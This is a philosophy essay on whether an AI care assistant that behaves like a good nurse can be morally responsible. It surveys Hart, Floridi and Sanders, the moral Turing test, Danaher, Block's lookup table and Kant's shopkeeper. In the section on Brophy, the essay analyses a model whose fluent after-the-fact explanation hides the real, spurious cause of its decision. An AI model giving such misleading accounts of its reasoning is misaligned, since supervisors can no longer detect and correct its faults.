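# Moral behaviour, inner process and responsibility

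## The question, and the kinds of responsibility and process it involves

An agent is morally responsible when it can be appropriate to praise or blame it for what it does. Philosophers developed most theories of responsibility with adult humans in mind, and one adult can usually assume that another's decent conduct comes from a mental life much like their own. Some artificial systems now act as a decent person would in a fair range of situations, but through different inner processes. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such conduct can make a system morally responsible, and about how far to rely on it in untested situations.

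A confused patient on a hospital ward asks the night nurse for his painkiller, having forgotten that he had it an hour ago. The nurse gently tells him that a second dose so soon could harm him, refuses to give it, and calls a doctor because the patient is still in pain. On another ward that night, a patient in the same state asks an automated care assistant for the same drug. The assistant is a machine whose words and actions come from a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it). It does the same things in the same order as the nurse, and neither patient comes to harm. What, if anything, does anyone owe the nurse that nobody owes the assistant?

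In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, first published in 2006, Sullins asked a similar question, whether a nurse's moral duties and rights carry over when the caregiver is a robot. He saw three possible answers. The morality of the situation might be an illusion created by clever programming. It might be partly moral, with something missing in the robot. Or it might be a moral situation like any other. Sullins defended the last answer, though he granted that nobody had yet built a robot that could do a nurse's whole job.

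### Senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish four senses of "responsibility", which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. The nurse may well be responsible in all four senses at once, so they are easy to confuse.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. Both the assistant and the telephone are causally responsible for the doctor's arrival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it.

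The nurse is also responsible for the patients on her ward, in the sense that looking after them is her job. A hospital can give the assistant the same duties. Those duties determine what ought to happen on the ward at night, but not whether the assistant is the kind of thing that can be blamed when it doesn't happen.

Legal liability can arise without moral fault. Product Law Perspective (2026) reports that a European Union directive puts the providers of AI systems under strict product liability, like the makers of physical goods, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person need not prove negligence. If a defect led the assistant to hand over the second dose, its maker could owe the patient compensation even if nobody at the company had behaved badly and nobody blamed the assistant.

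Moral responsibility is closest to Hart's capacity sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's first approximation is that judging a person morally responsible means crediting them with certain powers and seeing their behaviour as arising "in the right way" from the use of those powers. The phrase "in the right way" concerns process, and much of the dispute is over how much it requires. The same encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most analyses share: the agent has a causal connection to the outcome, knows and can consider the possible consequences, and chooses freely. The nurse meets all three on any ordinary reading. The assistant meets the causal condition, but much of the disagreement is about whether it considers or chooses anything.

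The philosopher Gary Watson further divides moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. As Levy summarises it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an action is attributable to someone when it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, and she is accountable for it when sanctions would be fair. Suppose the nurse had given the second dose because she wanted the patient to stop bothering her. Calling her callous attributes the act to her. If the ward manager demands an explanation and suspends her, he is holding her accountable, which raises a question of fairness that calling her callous does not. Watson thought that a person whose circumstances had made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for a standard might deserve milder treatment for breaking it, even though the act was fully attributable to them.

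So one can ask whether the assistant's conduct expresses any character or judgement of its own. One can also ask whether it would be fair, or even make sense, to demand that the assistant answer for what it does and to punish it. A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the other.

*Worthy of Praise*, an essay on gratitude and esteem, argues that praiseworthiness belongs with attributability and does not simply mirror accountability for wrongs. If so, what we owe the nurse, if anything, depends mainly on whether she refused out of concern for the patient. We may also owe her little, because minimally decent behaviour seems too little to earn praise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and declining to overdose a patient is close to the minimum for a nurse. The nurse and the assistant may differ more sharply in what people could appropriately say to each of them after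 a fatal dose.

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly, and a "moral patient" is a being that others can wrong. In the shorthand of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agents have responsibilities and patients have rights. The confused man in the bed shows that someone can be owed moral treatment without being held responsible. A nurse who drugged him carelessly would wrong him, but if he hit her in his confusion she would probably not resent it. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" started much of the modern debate, held that some people are temporarily exempt from all blame because nobody can reasonably demand better of them. Most animals are permanently exempt. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), they largely lack the capacity for moral thought and so cannot bear moral responsibility even if they have free will. The assistant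 might be the reverse case, something that can do wrong but that nobody can wrong. There are few familiar examples of this (companies, perhaps), so it would be unwise to rely heavily on intuitions about it.

### Four ways a process can differ

"Process" here means whatever inside an agent leads from its situation to its behaviour, including its reasons, computations and experiences. The assistant's process differs from the nurse's on at least one reading of this definition, and possibly on four.

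The nurse has neurons and the assistant has silicon chips, but this difference in material shows little on its own. If a surgeon replaced the nurse's neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same work, it would be odd to withdraw one's thanks because of the chips. Anyone tempted to do so probably suspects that something else, such as feeling, was lost with the neurons.

They very likely differ in method of computation, which is a separate matter because the same material can carry out different methods. For example, one nurse may check a dose by counting the hours on the chart, and another by recalling the ward's rule for that drug. The assistant's language model repeatedly calculates which piece of text should come next, and what it writes about its reasons may not describe that calculation. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) discusses this "facsimile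 problem", in which the design of these models doesn't guarantee that the process behind a moral answer has the same structure as the reasoning in the answer. The process could still have that structure.

The nurse and the assistant may differ in the reasons they respond to. The nurse refuses because a second dose would harm the man. The assistant's refusal might depend on that same fact, or on something that usually accompanies it, such as the word "again" in the request, because refusals after that word scored well in training. The difference wouldn't be visible that night, but it would show if the doctor had changed the prescription so that another dose was now safe and due, or if a patient asked for a dangerous amount in other words. Philosophers use the term reasons-responsiveness for the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. Humans fall short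 of it too, for example when a nurse refuses only because an inspector is watching.

Finally, the nurse and the assistant may differ in whether they have conscious experience at all. The nurse presumably feels something as she talks to the patient, such as worry, tenderness and some irritation at the hour. The assistant may experience nothing, even if its computations track every reason that hers do. Conscious experience of this kind is usually called phenomenal consciousness. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, reviewed the debate on artificial moral agents and found that most participants assume humans have such experience and machines lack it, but disagree about whether it matters.

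"The process differs" can be a claim about the assistant's material, its method, the reasons it tracks, or whether it has experience. These are separate claims, because silicon might carry out a method much like the brain's, and a method quite unlike the brain's might track exactly the right reasons, with or without any experience. They also need different evidence. Inspecting the hardware shows what the assistant is made of, but learning which reasons it tracks requires varying the situation and watching what it does, or tracing what drives its choices from within. Someone who moves from "it runs on chips" to "it doesn't care about the patient" has switched from a claim about material to a different claim, perhaps without noticing.

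### Two objections

Two quite different worries about the assistant begin from the same observation. The constitutive objection is about what responsibility consists in:

1. The assistant's behaviour matches the nurse's.
2. The process behind the assistant's behaviour differs from the process behind the nurse's.
3. Moral responsibility depends on some feature of an agent's process.
4. The assistant's process lacks that feature.
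5. So the assistant is not morally responsible, however well it behaves.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premise 1 is a concession, and it is more plausible than it was a few years ago. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. The difference in premise 2 is at most a reason to suspect that premise 4 is true, because a process can be very unlike the nurse's and still have the relevant feature.

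The answer therefore depends on which feature that is, and critics have named several. For the philosopher Deborah Johnson, it is having beliefs and desires of one's own that cause the act. Carissa Véliz names sentience, and calls machines that act morally without it "moral zombies". Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä think that engineering and programming undermine the autonomy a moral agent needs, so the history of the process matters as well as how it works now. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that a machine cannot suffer from punishment as a human does, so responsibility has to stay with the people who build and use it, even when its behaviour looks fully aligned with human values. These arguments are separate, so a reply to Johnson does not answer Véliz.

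The predictive objection is about evidence:

1. The assistant's behaviour has matched the nurse's in the situations that people have observed.
2. The process behind the assistant's behaviour differs from the process behind the nurse's, and is unfamiliar.
3. Past behaviour is good evidence about new situations only where there is reason to think that the process will go on producing the same kind of behaviour there.
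4. People have much of that reason for the nurse, whose process resembles their own, and little of it for the assistant.
5. So the assistant's good record is poor evidence about what it will do in new situations.

Here the difference in process matters more directly, because a nurse's likeness to other people is part of what entitles a hospital to trust her in an emergency unlike any she has faced. Differences in material or experience matter only if they change behaviour somewhere. The worry is mostly about method and tracked reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the danger as a model that imitates the surface form of moral reasoning but lacks stable commitments. This worry comes in degrees, and more evidence, such as a thousand further nights on the ward with awkward cases among them, would reduce it. That evidence would not answer Véliz unless sentience shows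 in behaviour.

Either objection can succeed even if the other fails. Suppose engineers proved that the assistant would refuse a harmful dose in every possible situation, but responsibility requires experience and the assistant has none. The hospital could then trust the assistant completely, but the assistant would deserve no credit for refusing. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) comes close to this position as a practical policy. It sets aside whether a language model can be a moral agent and focuses only on whether the system, with safeguards around it, reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do.

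Now suppose instead that the assistant has every feature that responsibility could require, but its mind is so strange that nobody can predict what it will do next week. The constitutive objection then fails, but the predictive one still stands. People are often both responsible for their actions and unreliable, and we would have much less use for blame if responsible agents never did anything unexpected and bad.

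Whether an assistant deserves credit and whether people can rely on it are easy to confuse because one fact can bear on both. If the assistant refuses because of the word "again", it lacks a feature that many philosophers require for responsibility, and it will also go wrong when the word appears without the danger or the danger without the word. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on how to test for moral competence (producing morally appropriate outputs because of the considerations that make them appropriate), told UAB Reporter (2026): "You can perform well but not understand." This could be a remark about what the model deserves credit for or a warning about relying on it, and each reading needs its own argument.

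### Two views of moral agency

Much of the literature on artificial agents is divided on the related question of what it takes to be a moral agent. On the standard view, as Behdadi and Munthe define it, a moral agent must have rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness. On this view, behaviour like the nurse's is only a sign of these inner states, and a machine that lacks them does nothing right or wrong.

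Functionalists about moral agency hold that it requires only the right patterns of behaviour and reaction. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, the clearest defenders of this view in the debate, require only that an agent interact with its environment, change its own state without immediate outside influence, and adapt how it changes state in response to the results.

A functionalist about agency can accept the constitutive objection. Floridi and Sanders separate agency from moral responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. They compare artificial agents to dogs, which can be the source of good or bad acts and which people correct without holding them morally responsible. They would call a misbehaving assistant "accountable", meaning that people may modify or delete it, which is much less than Watson meant by the term.

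The functionalist view also does not answer the predictive objection. It makes agency depend on a pattern of behaviour, and one quiet night with one patient is a very small part of that pattern. If the pattern has to include what the assistant would do in situations nobody has observed, a functionalist needs an answer to the predictive objection before calling the assistant a moral agent.

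## The case that moral behaviour is enough

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders first decide which facts about a thing an observer may use, a choice they call a "level of abstraction", and only then ask whether the thing is an agent. They do not try to list every situation in which a moral agent would have to behave well.

### Agents without minds

Strictly, a level of abstraction is a finite set of observables, which are features with a stated range of possible values. Floridi and Sanders imagine three people discussing an object without naming it. Anne, a collector, mentions its anti-theft device and single owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, mentions the replacement engine and worn leather. Carole, an economist, mentions the price of spare parts. The object is probably a car, and all three describe it correctly. Floridi and Sanders suspect that people who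 disagree about whether something is an agent are often likewise using different observables without saying so. They don't treat all levels as equally good, since levels can be compared by how much they explain.

Floridi and Sanders describe a thing at a given level by its states and the rules for moving between them. It is an agent at that level if it is interactive, independent and adaptable. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules themselves, so that it appears to learn from experience. Floridi and Sanders called independence "autonomy". Behdadi and Munthe renamed it because philosophers usually mean something much stronger by "autonomy", while writers on combat robots often mean only that no human is directly in control.

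Very simple machines can meet these conditions. One of Floridi and Sanders's examples is Menace, a noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads and described in 1961. Each of some 300 boxes stands for a position on the board, and the coloured beads inside stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. The operator takes out a bead for each move Menace made if it loses and adds more of those beads if it draws or wins, so after enough games Menace stops losing.

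Someone who watches a single game sees a player that is interactive and independent but does not learn. Over a whole tournament, they would see its play improve, so at that level Menace is an agent. But someone who can look inside the boxes sees that the beads are part of the machine's state and that one fixed rule governs them throughout, so at that level Menace is not an agent.

Floridi and Sanders accept this result. For most modern software they favour the level that hides the code, because users have no access to it. The ward assistant would pass at that level if it changed how it dealt with a patient after seeing how he reacted. It might fail at the level of an engineer who could see fixed rules working on stored text. The nurse might fail too, if anyone could see the complete state of her brain and the laws that govern it. This may be harmless in a scheme for classifying agents, but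 whether the nurse is to blame for a mistake shouldn't depend on how much someone else knows about her brain.

Floridi and Sanders call an action "morally qualifiable" if it can cause moral good or evil, and they count any agent capable of such an action as a moral agent. They describe two agents, H and W, who look after a hospital patient. Both record her condition, adjust the room and revise their methods based on earlier successes and failures. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. One agent is human and the other is artificial, but an observer limited to the chosen level of abstraction cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

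They also propose a way to judge such agents good or evil. Someone chooses a function of the observables and a limit, called the tolerance, that the function's value must not exceed. An agent is good if it always stays within the limit, and evil if any action breaches it. For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients, the function might measure the difference between the patients' actual and desired well-being. For the care assistant, it could be the number of harmful doses it hands over, with a tolerance of zero. Humans set the tolerance by their own ethical judgement, and the agent needn't know about it. The philosopher Fabio Fossa makes the related point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) that the definition of a moral action applies regardless of who decides what counts as good or evil.

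Floridi and Sanders answer the objection that machines have no goals by saying that one could add goal-directed behaviour to the observable features required, and plenty of machines would still pass. Others object that machines lack intentional states (states that are about something, such as beliefs and wishes). Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody has guaranteed access to another's mind, so an analysis should keep to what is observable. They also think an agent is free enough if it could have acted differently had it chosen differently. That reply needs more argument, because critics such as Deborah Johnson doubt that a machine chooses anything in the relevant sense.

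The objection Floridi and Sanders take most seriously is that artificial agents are not responsible for what they do. They agree that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent, but they hold that finding the source of a good or evil act is a separate task from deciding whether that source deserves praise or blame. Parents judge the conduct of small children long before anyone holds the children responsible. Oedipus tried hard not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother, so he was the source of both evils without being responsible for them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) quotes their distinction. An agent is "morally accountable" for an outcome if it is the source of it and the outcome is morally good or evil. To be responsible too, it "needs to show the right intentional states".

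Floridi and Sanders's 2004 paper makes responsibility depend on intentional states, and therefore on something about process, so it answers less of the question about the assistant than some readers suppose. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), for instance, credits Floridi with the view that people can attribute moral responsibility to a system because of its functional capacities, whether or not it has experiences. The 2004 paper supports the more modest claim that people can respond to harm without settling whether the assistant has a mind. If it hands over a fatal dose, they can call the result a moral evil, identify the assistant as its source, and repair or withdraw it. Floridi has compared this kind of repair, which is very different from blame, to raising a river's banks after a flood.

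### The moral Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a computer should pass a test of intelligence if human judges, exchanging typed messages with it and with a person, could not tell which was which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the idea to ethics in 2000. In their moral Turing test, the conversation is about morality, and a machine that the judges cannot tell from a human counts as morally intelligent on at least some definitions. Because a machine could fail by giving better answers than the human, they added a comparative version, in which the judge says which answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

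In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) reported what they believed was the first systematic trial of both versions. They used GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced several times, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers used ten short descriptions of misconduct. Five were moral wrongs, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each act was or was not wrong, and kept the highest-rated answer for each. They asked GPT-4 the same question with a limit of 600 characters, and kept its first answer. They then showed all ten pairs of answers to a representative sample of US adults. Of these, 299 completed the survey and 286 remained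 after attention and comprehension checks.

The participants first compared the two answers in each pair on ten qualities, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. Only seven people guessed that something other than a human might have been involved. Scores ran from −10, for someone who preferred the computer's answer in all ten pairs, to +10, for someone who always preferred the human's. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and for agreement, and −1 for virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not differ reliably. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. The preference for its answers was widespread but mild, since the overall median of −1.4 means that a typical participant favoured the computer in only one or two more pairs than the human.

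The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, and asked participants which one. The typical participant chose correctly about seven times in ten, and 80% of participants were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original version of the test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that its answers may have stood out because they were better, but about 70% of participants mentioned word choice as a clue, and about 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'.

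Even a pass would have shown fairly little. The participants read short explanations of why an act was wrong, and in most cases the wrong was obvious. They could not ask follow-up questions, and GPT-4 never had to act, whereas the nurse and the assistant had to refuse a man in pain and decide whether to wake a doctor. The researchers themselves worried that people might accept harmful moral advice because it sounded good. If so, a high score from such judges could be a warning sign.

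In the same survey, participants rated it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever become conscious (2.28 on average on a five-point scale) but leaned towards holding AI systems responsible for the information they share (3.52). The question did not specify the kind of responsibility, so they may have had something like product liability in mind.

The test still has defenders, including Bohn, who argues for it in *The Moral Turing Test* and has since published a reply to a critic, Diane Proudfoot. But even a much more demanding test, with long conversations and real decisions, would show only that the machine's behaviour matches a person's, and we would need a further argument to conclude that the machine is responsible for what it does.

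### The argument from other minds

Nobody has observed the nurse's concern for her patient directly. The ward manager infers it from what the nurse says and does, and holds her responsible partly on that basis. If the assistant says and does the same things, the manager seems to have the same evidence about the assistant. Accepting that evidence for the nurse but dismissing it for the assistant then looks inconsistent.

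Floridi and Sanders conclude from this that moral agency should not require hidden mental states. Johansson allows that it may require beliefs, desires and perhaps consciousness, but thinks we should treat anything with the usual outward signs as if it had them. Behdadi and Munthe, who compare the two views, point out that Johansson's proposal weakens the case for Floridi and Sanders's view. If we can keep the mental requirement and judge whether it is met by looking at behaviour, there is less reason to drop it.

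The philosopher John Danaher calls his theory of this second type ethical behaviourism. He started from a controversy over Sophia, a humanlike robot to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in 2017. Critics objected that making a machine look and act like a person could not give it moral standing. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher argues that if a robot is "roughly performatively equivalent" to a being that everyone agrees has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status. The equivalence has to be consistent but need not be exact, because no two people behave exactly alike. For example, if a robot consistently behaved like an animal in pain, people might have a duty not to damage it or erase its memories without a strong reason.

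Danaher's claim is about evidence. He does not deny that minds exist, or that sentience might be what ultimately makes a being matter. But he argues that nobody can inspect another's sentience, so it can guide conduct only if people can recognise it by outward signs. For the same reason, he would treat a "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that behaves just like a human but has no experiences, like anyone else. When a reviewer asked about a confirmed zombie, Danaher answered that nobody could confirm that a being was one, because no evidence could outweigh its behaviour.

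Danaher's principle concerns a robot's moral status, or what we owe to it, and not when it deserves praise or blame. Extending the principle to responsibility requires the further premise that behaviour is as good a guide to what makes an agent responsible as it is to what makes a being matter morally. The principle does not include that premise, and there are reasons to doubt it.

We judge people's responsibility by more than their conduct. Suppose the nurse gives a fatal dose, and it later turns out that a colleague had put a sedative in her coffee. We would then blame the colleague instead, even though the discovery doesn't change what the nurse did. We treat adults as responsible by default and look into the causes of their behaviour when something seems wrong.

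Danaher could reply that a blood test is observable too, since he defines behaviour broadly, as all outwardly observable patterns, including the functional operations of the brain. But on that definition, what happens inside the assistant's computer should also count as behaviour. The machine and the nurse would then have to be roughly equivalent in their inner workings as well as in what they say and do, and that equivalence is in doubt. The argument from other minds gets much of its appeal from a narrower sense of "behaviour", which covers only what a patient at the bedside could see.

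Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, makes a related criticism, asking what kind of inference leads from behaviour to moral status. It could be an argument from analogy, in which this robot behaves like a dog, so we should treat it like one. But analogies give only moderate support, and they fail when there is nothing to compare the robot with. Smids imagines a robot that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when someone hits it, and responds to kind words by wagging its tail like a dog and spinning like a cat. No animal behaves like that, but if a robot dog's pain behaviour is a reason to think it sentient, this robot's behaviour should be too.

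Smids thinks that people attribute mental states to others by inferring to the best explanation. When someone hits a dog and it screams, shrinks away and later avoids its attacker, the best explanation is that the dog felt pain. This kind of inference works even for creatures quite unlike us. Many philosophers also regard it as the strongest answer to how we know that other people have minds. When a mother gives her child fruit and says she wants the child to grow up healthy, the best explanation is that she loves the child and believes fruit is healthy.

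Once the inference takes this form, other evidence can strengthen or defeat it. Smids argues that people should consider how a robot was designed and what its designers intended. If engineers wired a recording of a dog's scream to a pressure sensor, that explains the scream without any appeal to pain. Smids also notes that people already reason this way. Owners of robot pets such as Aibo and Paro often respond to them as if they had feelings, but when asked directly, most say they know the robots have no feelings.

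The same consideration applies to the assistant's kindness. Its makers trained it on enormous amounts of human writing, no doubt including many conversations between kind nurses and frightened patients, so it could have learned to produce kind words whether or not it cares about anyone. Its words are therefore weaker evidence of care than the same words from the nurse, though this does not show that it doesn't care.

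A defender of the machine can reply that the nurse also learned what to say, from her parents, her training and other nurses, and nobody thinks this shows that her concern isn't real. The reply is fair up to a point, because a causal history defeats the inference only if it explains the behaviour without involving the feature being inferred. The recorded scream is a clear case of this, but the language model is not, because training a system to respond well to many different patients might produce one that tracks their needs. Knowing about the training probably does more to weaken an inference about experience, since human writing is full of descriptions of feelings that a model could learn to reproduce.

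### A machine that looks up its answers

In his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism", the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in which an obviously inadequate process produces faultless behaviour. He imagined a machine that could pass a Turing test of fixed length, say an hour. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of that length. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that any intelligence on display belongs to its programmers.

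A care assistant could in principle work the same way, with a kind and correct reply stored for every point in every conversation. Its makers would have to match each reply to the whole conversation so far. The right answer to a request for a painkiller may change once the person has had their evening dose, so a table that used only the latest remark would sometimes cause overdoses.

This is what makes the table so large. Suppose the patient can say any of 1,000 things at each turn, which is far fewer than a real patient could say. After *n* turns, the number of conversations that the table must cover is

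1,000ⁿ = 10³ⁿ.

The table would have 1,000 entries after one turn, a million after two, and 10³⁰ after ten. After 27 turns it would have 10⁸¹, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Better hardware would hardly help, because each extra turn multiplies the table by 1,000, or about ten doublings, so doubling the storage would add only a tenth of a turn.

Block knew that nobody could ever build his machine, but he replied that it only has to be possible in principle, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The same reply works for responsibility. The claim that the right behaviour makes an agent responsible, whatever is going on inside it, is false if even one possible agent behaves that way without being responsible.

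The full table would be larger than the universe, so one might distrust intuitions about whether it is responsible. A table covering only three turns would work the same way, and its roughly one billion entries would fit on an ordinary computer. Few people would blame that machine for handing over a fatal dose. They would blame whoever wrote the entry, because the only weighing of the danger happened when that person wrote it. Covering more turns adds more entries by the same writers, and it is hard to see how that could make the machine deserve blame.

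The lookup table is also a problem for anyone who extends Danaher's reasoning to responsibility. He can say that nobody could ever confirm that a being is a zombie, but he cannot say this about the table, because someone could inspect its contents. Floridi and Sanders could still accept the table as a moral agent at a level of abstraction that hides its contents, because by "moral agent" they mean only a source of good and evil.

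In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky and colleagues use tables to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They compare the user's view of an artificial agent with the designer's, and distinguish tables that the agent can modify from those it cannot. From the designer's view, an agent with an unmodifiable table is plainly different from a human. They conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They still hold the designer responsible when the agent can change its own programming, because the designer's limits influence how it changes. This last claim concerns where the agent's conduct came from, which is a separate issue from how the agent works now.

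Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table, does not refute the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of a suitable process. Its impossibility supports that claim. No table could cover a whole night of open conversation, so an assistant that gets through hundreds of such nights must somehow be using what different situations have in common. This rules out a lookup table, but not other shallow processes, such as a learned reaction to the word "again".

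### The charge of chauvinism

Concluding from Block's machine that every process unlike the nurse's is suspect would be a mistake, one that defenders of artificial moral agents call chauvinism. Visitors from another planet might keep their promises, apologise when they broke them, and change their conduct when shown that they had been unfair, yet have no neurons and reason by steps that no human could follow. Refusing to hold them responsible just because of those differences would be prejudice. Block's own position allows for such visitors, because he held that intelligence depends on the kind of process behind the behaviour but did not require that process to be human.

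A fair objection to the assistant must therefore name a missing feature and explain why responsibility requires it. The complaint against the lookup table meets this standard, because it would apply equally to a table made of neurons. The objection that the assistant only predicts text does not meet it until someone identifies what text prediction leaves out and shows that the assistant actually lacks it.

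In *Black Box Deployed*, Matthew Brophy answers the charge that simulated ethics is fakery by asking whether critics would hold people to the same standard. He cites work by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Joshua Greene suggesting that people often reach moral verdicts quickly and emotionally and find the reasons afterwards. If reasons made up after the fact disqualify a language model, they would disqualify much of human morality too.

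The reply works against critics who compare machines with an ideal reasoner who doesn't exist. It does less to show that the nurse and the assistant are alike. The nurse may have come up with her explanation about the dose afterwards, but she might still have refused because the man was in danger. Most accounts focus on what moved her, and a shared habit of inventing explanations does not show that the same sort of thing moved the assistant.

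The charge of chauvinism is also weak against the predictive objection, which treats an agent's similarity to humans only as evidence of what it will do and does not assume that human processes are superior.

### Inferring capacities from novel conduct

If human likeness isn't required and good behaviour isn't automatically enough, the next question is what behaviour would be strong evidence of the right capacities. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) looks for an answer in two game-playing machines. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers explained its success by its massive search through possible moves and the rules humans had given it for evaluating positions. They did not think it understood chess. When AlphaGo and its successors later beat the best players of the board game Go, the explanations changed. These programs had learned partly by playing against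 themselves, and they found moves that professionals then began to study and adopt. Lu thinks it is hard to deny that AlphaGo had some insight into Go, although it did not acquire it in a human way.

Lu draws the same contrast in ethics. A machine that behaves well by applying its makers' rules shows only that it conforms to morality. But if a machine handled new cases well, developed principles its makers had not supplied, and taught people something about morality, the best explanation might be that it can, for itself, work out which moral principles to follow, form intentions based on them, and revise them when they conflict. Lu defines these three capacities by what they do and does not require consciousness for any of them.

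Lu grants that a perfect mimic could show all the same signs, but answers that scientists accept the best explanation without first excluding every imaginable alternative. The calculation about Block's table supports this answer, because a table too big for the universe is not a serious rival explanation of anything a real machine does.

But the comparison with Go has a weakness. AlphaGo's strange moves counted as insight because they won games, and ethics has no equivalent of winning. Suppose one night the assistant gives a patient the second dose after all, and defends this with a principle no nurse has heard before. It may have noticed something the profession had missed, or it may have gone badly wrong, and the principle's novelty does not help to decide which. People would have to assess the principle itself, and they would probably find it most convincing if it was close to what they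 already believed.

Lu also denies that current language models have the three capacities, on the ground that they predict text and respond to training signals from human raters. This is in tension with the AlphaGo example, because AlphaGo also learned from a signal, whether it had won, and Lu does not count that against it. If training by reward can produce insight into Go, then learning from rewards does not by itself show that a language model lacks moral insight, and one would have to find out what the training produced.

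Lu draws no conclusion about responsibility. A machine with all three capacities would have an ethics of its own, but Lu says that full responsibility might also require experience, embodiment or some other psychological feature. Floridi, Sanders and Danaher, whom people cite for the view that behaviour is enough, do not claim that it is enough for responsibility either. Mark Coeckelbergh comes closer to that claim with his idea of "virtual" responsibility, which is based on how artificial agents appear to people.

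Brophy is more restrictive than Lu. He assumes that language models are not moral agents and suggests that blame for what they do probably belongs to some combination of designers, companies and regulators. Older criteria for giving machines morally sensitive work, such as full transparency and strict predictability, suited programs whose rules people could read. Nobody can read the rules of a large language model, so he proposes ten criteria based mainly on observable performance.

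Several of Brophy's criteria concern ordinary moral conduct. The system should make decisions that people would find defensible, that fit the context and that are faithful to its stated values, and it should acknowledge when a moral question is open to reasonable disagreement. Brophy also wants it to withstand attempts to trick it, accept correction, work without constant supervision, and explain its decisions in a way people can use. Trustworthiness mostly means doing well on the other criteria. The most ambitious criterion is "moral imagination", which he illustrates with *Huckleberry Finn*. A model trained on texts from the slave-owning American South might condemn Huck for helping Jim escape from slavery, and Brophy would like a model that could move beyond the moral views in its training texts.

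Brophy compares such a system to an actor who plays a virtuous person without being one, and he accepts this so long as the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. This is a reasonable policy for hospitals, but it depends mostly on the system being reliable, including in situations where nobody has tested it. Brophy admits that existing tools cannot rigorously guarantee this, and he describes his criteria as partly aspirational.

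A more specific difficulty is that a model's explanation can hide a moral fault. He accepts that a language model may produce its explanation after the decision, and that the explanation may not describe what caused the decision. If the explanation is still coherent and ethically well reasoned, he calls it "sound confabulation" and thinks it can help people find and correct moral faults. Suppose the assistant refuses the second dose because the patient said "again", and then explains that two doses so close together could harm him. The explanation is correct, so a supervisor who reads it will approve, without learning that the word "again" caused the refusal.

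## Acting for moral reasons and merely matching them

A supervisor who reads the assistant's explanation wants to know whether the assistant really refused because of the danger to the patient. Philosophers often introduce the same question about people with a story about a shopkeeper.

### Kant's shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, including children and customers too inexperienced to notice if he overcharged them. He does this because it is good for business, and he has no particular affection for his customers. In Kant's terms, the merchant acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, since he does what honesty requires but not because honesty requires it.

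Kant concludes that the merchant's fair prices have no moral worth. Moral worth is the credit an agent earns for a right act because of why they did it. For Kant, it depends on the agent's "maxim", the principle they act on, and not on what the act achieves. Other causes could have produced the same good effects without any rational being willing them. For example, a locked medicine cabinet would have kept the second dose from the patient as well as the nurse did, but it would deserve no moral credit.

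Velleman contrasts this merchant with a shopkeeper who would like to short-change his customers and refrains only because duty forbids it. Kant gives the moral credit to this less likeable man, an idea Velleman finds among the most puzzling in the *Groundwork*. Kant applies the same standard to kindness. Someone who helps others because he enjoys making them happy deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". If grief then destroys his sympathy and he still helps, purely from duty, his help has moral worth for the first time. By this standard, a nurse who refuses the second dose only out of tenderness earns no moral credit either.

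High scores in training explain how the assistant came to refuse such requests, but they don't show that it now refuses in order to score well. Similarly, a man whose parents gave him sweets for telling the truth may have grown up honest. The shopkeeper, by contrast, wants the profit now, and would presumably raise his prices if that paid better.

### What an agent must respond to

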